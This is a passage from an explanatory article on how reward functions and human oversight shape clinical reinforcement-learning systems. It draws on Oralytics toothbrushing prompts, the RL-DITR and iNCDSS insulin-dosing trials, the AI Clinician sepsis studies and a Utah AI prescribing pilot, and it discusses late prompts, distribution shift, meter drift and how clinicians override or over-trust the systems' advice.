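The penalty is measured in seconds of brushing, which makes it easy to interpret. For example, if ξ₁ and ξ₂ are both 10 and someone who brushes well has had prompts 60% of the time, another prompt is worth sending only if it adds more than 10 seconds. There is no penalty for prompting someone who brushes badly and has had as many prompts. If both have had prompts 85% of the time, the next one has to add more than 20 seconds for the good brusher and 10 for the bad one.

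Experts on the team chose the thresholds, basing one of them, 111, on the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people. The researchers tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in a simulation based on 13 people from another study. Neither study had sent any messages, so the researchers had no data on how people react to too many of them, and the size of the penalty depended on assumptions.

The cost also covers less than the word "burden" suggests. The program's bandit algorithm optimizes only the immediate reward, so the cost stands in for the brushing that patients would later skip if they got too many prompts. A person who hates the messages but keeps brushing therefore counts as having no burden. That is reasonable for a program with little data, but patients might want their irritation to count in its own right.

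### What happened in the Oralytics trial

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, report that the service choosing the prompts failed twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. The team had prepared for such failures by having the program draw up a schedule each morning for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no update could follow the last schedule it had. If the program couldn't build a schedule, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. Another fault saved seven people's data incorrectly, which left 72 people for the analysis.

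The researchers also asked whether the program had learned anything. Lucky results can look like learning, so for each of 16 situations they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then compared the program's conclusions with those from the real trial. The program had learned that prompts help in the evening for people who had brushed badly, had few recent prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, and chance was an unlikely explanation. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning for people who already brush well, have had several prompts and use the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably luck.

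The program used one policy for everybody. In the simulation, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with this shared policy and 69.4 seconds with a separate policy for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling the data was worthwhile. Pooling did no harm on average, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to affect anyone's dental health.

The team left the question of whether the prompts improved brushing overall to its main health analysis, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Everyone in the trial had the app and the toothbrush, so the trial can compare brushing at times with and without a prompt but can't measure the effect of the whole programme.

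### Prompts that arrived too late

Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found a more basic problem in the same trial. People gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the app used those times throughout. In the 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and some brushing, the brushing came first 47.6% of the time. There were 3,319 periods with a prompt in all, so about 26% of prompts reached people who had already brushed. (The papers disagree about the intended timing. This one has the prompts going out at the stated brushing time, and the earlier ones an hour before it.)

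Late prompts also distort what the program learns. If the reward covers the same half-day periods, the program attributes to a late prompt brushing that came before it. Suppose a timely prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing and a late one adds nothing. With 26% of prompts late, the average effect appears to be 7.4 seconds, and a program that subtracts 8 seconds from the reward for each prompt will stop sending them, even though nothing in the reward formula is wrong. Comparing timestamps after the first few weeks would have exposed the problem.

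Gullapalli and colleagues then predicted each person's brushing time from that person's own record. When they replayed the trial data, the share of brushing that fell within three hours after a scheduled prompt rose from 43% to 54%. A new trial uses this method. According to BiotechHunter's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the plan is to enrol 230 people and give only one group the coaching. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists brushing over 19 weeks as the main outcome. Data collection for that outcome should finish in May 2027.

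### Insulin doses in Shanghai

A wrong dose of insulin can do far more damage than an unwanted message. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part of it predicts how a patient's glucose will change, and the other part learns doses by trying them on those predictions. Each glucose reading earns

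reward = −1 if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, otherwise 1 − (risk, capped at 15.5) / 7.75

The paper attributes the risk curve to Magni, but the constants are Kovatchev's. It also misplaces a bracket in the formula, so every reading would score −1 as printed. With the usual brackets, the reward is +1 at about 113 mg/dL, 0 at 180 and −1 from about 219 upwards. The reward drops from 0 to −1 when glucose falls below 70 and stays at −1 for all lower readings, so 69 and 35 score the same.

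Training also penalised the program for departing from the doses doctors had given. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it hard to tell how much the reward contributed to the results.

After several rounds of expert review, the team treated 16 patients for up to five days, and a doctor could reject any dose. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, time below it barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%), and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

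The trial had no comparison group, and these patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, with standard meals and daily dose changes. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians adjusting the doses would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11. Glucose fell by the same amount with the program.

A larger trial from the same hospital group appears to have tested a different kind of system. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients to a system called iNCDSS or to senior doctors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who developed iNCDSS, report in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* that their best model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and learns from examples.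 XGBoost isn't a reinforcement learning method and doesn't need a reward function for treatment.

| Study | Patients | Glucose control | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR, no comparison group | 16 | 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | 90.2% |
| iNCDSS, no comparison group | 23 | 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L | 97.8% |
| iNCDSS against senior doctors | 149 | 76.4% of time in range against 73.6% | 98.9% |

In the randomised trial, the difference of 2.7 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided beforehand that a lower limit above −6 would count as "not inferior", so iNCDSS met the criterion. This is good evidence for iNCDSS over five days on a specialist ward, but the trial didn't test RL-DITR's reward, and no randomised trial of RL-DITR seems to have appeared. Readers could easily miss the distinction between the two systems because reviews group such systems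 together. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review from October 2026, warns that "AI-assisted" covers a range of computational approaches.

### The AI Clinician in UK hospitals

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system rewarded only for survival, has moved slowly towards clinical use since its publication in 2018. Imperial College London planned two studies. The first uses "shadow mode", in which the program receives data from real patients but the doctors treating them don't see its advice. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists a target of 15 patients in two NHS trusts. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and was due to last about 19 months, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI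 Clinician XP1*.

The second study would run the program in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, including doctors as well as patients. The study would test whether the system can work in a busy unit, before a large randomised trial of patients' outcomes.

Neither study seems to have published results, so there is no public evidence yet of what happens to patients when doctors can see the AI Clinician's advice. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the shadow study as enrolling and the bedside study as not yet enrolling, while DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* gives the shadow study's status as unknown. The work may be further along than the listings suggest, because they often go out of date and the bedside study's entry describes the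 shadow study in the past tense. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, by Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues, reports the team's interviews with nine intensive-care clinicians and nurses in London about an AI tool for sepsis.

### Radiotherapy plans

A 2021 study by McIntosh and colleagues of radiotherapy for prostate cancer in Toronto showed a further weakness of shadow studies and expert reviews. Their program learned from past treatment plans, not from a reward. Doctors compared its plans with human-made plans without knowing which was which, first for 50 past patients and then for 50 patients who were about to receive the chosen plan.

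| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% |

Doctors chose the machine's plans less often once the choice affected a patient, but they still chose them more often than not, and planning took 47 hours instead of 118. The study doesn't show why the preference weakened. Doctors may have examined the plans more closely when a patient was waiting, or the human planners may have done better work on real cases.

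The result also matters for rewards learned from clinicians' comparisons. If a doctor's preferences differ between past cases and live ones, a reward fitted to thousands of past cases will contain that error too.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot began in Utah in October 2026. An AI from Nolla Health can issue a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot's limits on the AI are separate from any reward function it may have. It isn't publicly known what the system maximises or whether it uses reinforcement learning.

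The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, a limit that works like the masks described earlier. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, however bad its reward may be. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then reviews a weekly sample.

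The number of patients limits what each stage can detect. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 500 patients without one, the limit is 0.6%. That is probably good enough for skin creams, but the same schedule would relax oversight far too early for insulin or vasopressors.

### Patients unlike those in training

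The late prompts, the software breakdowns and the drop in doctors' preference for machine plans happened in studies with patients. Other failures are still predictions, based on simulators or on how these systems work.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated diabetes patients to study *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a program is trained and those in which it is used. They trained programs with eight algorithms designed to keep harm within a limit, for three combinations of diabetes type and treatment and three age groups. Programs that stayed within the limit on the training patients often exceeded it on new ones.

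If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in the training patients, the program learns to give 1.6 units for a reading of 200 and a target of 120. A new patient with the same reading but twice the sensitivity to insulin would get the same dose, which would lower their glucose by 160, to 40. This can happen even when the reward and the limit are both correct, because the program has no measurement that distinguishes the new patient from the training patients.

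Kwon and colleagues added a "shield", a separate program that forecasts each patient's glucose under the most likely doses and steers the policy away from dangerous ones. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends sugar. Adding the shield raised time in range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

The shield makes a risky dose less likely but does not forbid it. If the policy would choose a dose 90% of the time and the shield subtracts 5 from its score, the policy will still choose it about 6% of the time. The forecasts are also switched off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes readings that are already too low, because small errors there caused too many corrections.

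A hospital could look for this failure before launch by testing the policy on patients from a hospital or age group not used in training. After launch, it could compare each patient's predicted and actual glucose for the first day or two, and return the patient to ordinary dosing if the errors are large. The ward's average results might hide the problem, because a few very sensitive patients hardly change them.

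### When a measurement changes its meaning

A reward can also go wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose a hospital buys new glucose meters that read 10 mg/dL lower than the old ones. A patient who would have measured 75 now measures 65, and RL-DITR's reward for that reading falls from about +0.27 to −1. If the developers retrained the system on the new data, it would learn to give less insulin to patients whose glucose was fine.

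Oralytics depends on measurements that its designers don't control. Outside companies supplied both the app data and the toothbrush data, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). An update to the toothbrush's software could change what counts as pressing too hard, and so change the reward. Oralytics updated its policy every Sunday, so the changed reward would start to affect people within a week. A system with a fixed policy would keep its old reward until someone retrained it, but the new readings would still affect its choices immediately.

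Changes in practice can have the same effect. Obermeyer and colleagues found that spending is a poor measure of need when some patients have less access to care. A change in insurance rules would alter who those patients are. A successful program can even make its own reward less reliable. If doctors followed the OVISS rule and started vasopressin early in most patients, noradrenaline doses would fall across the unit, and a low dose would no longer mean that a patient was only mildly ill.

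None of these examples comes from a deployed treatment-planning system, but such problems are easy to guard against. A hospital can run old and new devices side by side for a few weeks. It can also keep a fixed set of patient records and recalculate their rewards after every software update, since any difference must come from the software. Finally, it can track an outcome that the reward leaves out, such as complications, and should investigate if the average reward rises for months while that outcome stays the same.

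### Overruling the program, or not

In nearly all these systems, a doctor is supposed to catch bad advice. An experiment at Imperial College London's simulation centre tested how well doctors do this when treating sepsis. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors examined six simulated patients and then saw dose recommendations, which the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion as catches raised the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%.

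That is a fairly good safety net, but it makes the override rate hard to interpret. Suppose 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe and doctors behave as they did in the experiment. For every 100 recommendations, they will stop an average of about 29 safe ones and 0.8 unsafe ones, so only about 1 override in 36 will involve unsafe advice. A hospital therefore needs to know why doctors overrode the program as well as how often. The doctors also paid no more attention to the AI's explanation when the advice was unsafe, so explanations may not help much.

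The Shanghai studies raise the opposite concern, that doctors may stop checking the advice. They followed 98.9% of iNCDSS's recommendations, which could mean either that this had happened or that the advice was excellent. When doctors reviewed RL-DITR's plans a second time, after working with the system for at least two weeks, they were willing to use more of them than before. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Trust is useful if the plans are good, but it would probably have grown about as much if they had been slightly worse. Including a few wrong doses in training exercises would show whether doctors still notice them.

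Both habits can spoil the data for the next version. Suppose the program recommends 10 units of insulin, the doctor gives 6, and the patient does well. If the system records the recommendation instead of the dose given, the next version will learn that 10 units was right. If doctors accept nearly every recommendation, the new records will contain few examples of other treatments, so off-policy evaluation will have little data for comparing them.

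### Who can change the reward?

Doctors can usually reject a recommendation but can't change the reward function behind it. In the RL-DITR trial, they could choose "adopt" or "reject" on the screen. A doctor who noticed that the system treated glucose levels of 69 and 35 mg/dL as equally bad could refuse individual doses, but only the developers could correct the reward function and retrain the system.

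Even a system's developers may have to wait before changing its reward function. Oralytics had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. Trella and colleagues avoided changing the algorithm during the trial because changes would have made it hard for other scientists to work out what the participants had received. They redesigned it for the next trial instead. For commercial medical software in the United States, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve certain future changes in advance. A new reward function that falls outside the approved changes may need a new review.

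These delays are reasonable, since a hurried change to a reward can cause new harm. But they mean a hospital needs measures it can take the same day, such as shortening the list of permitted treatments, tightening a dose limit or switching the program off. It should decide before launch who can order these measures, and at least one of those people should be someone who sees the patients.
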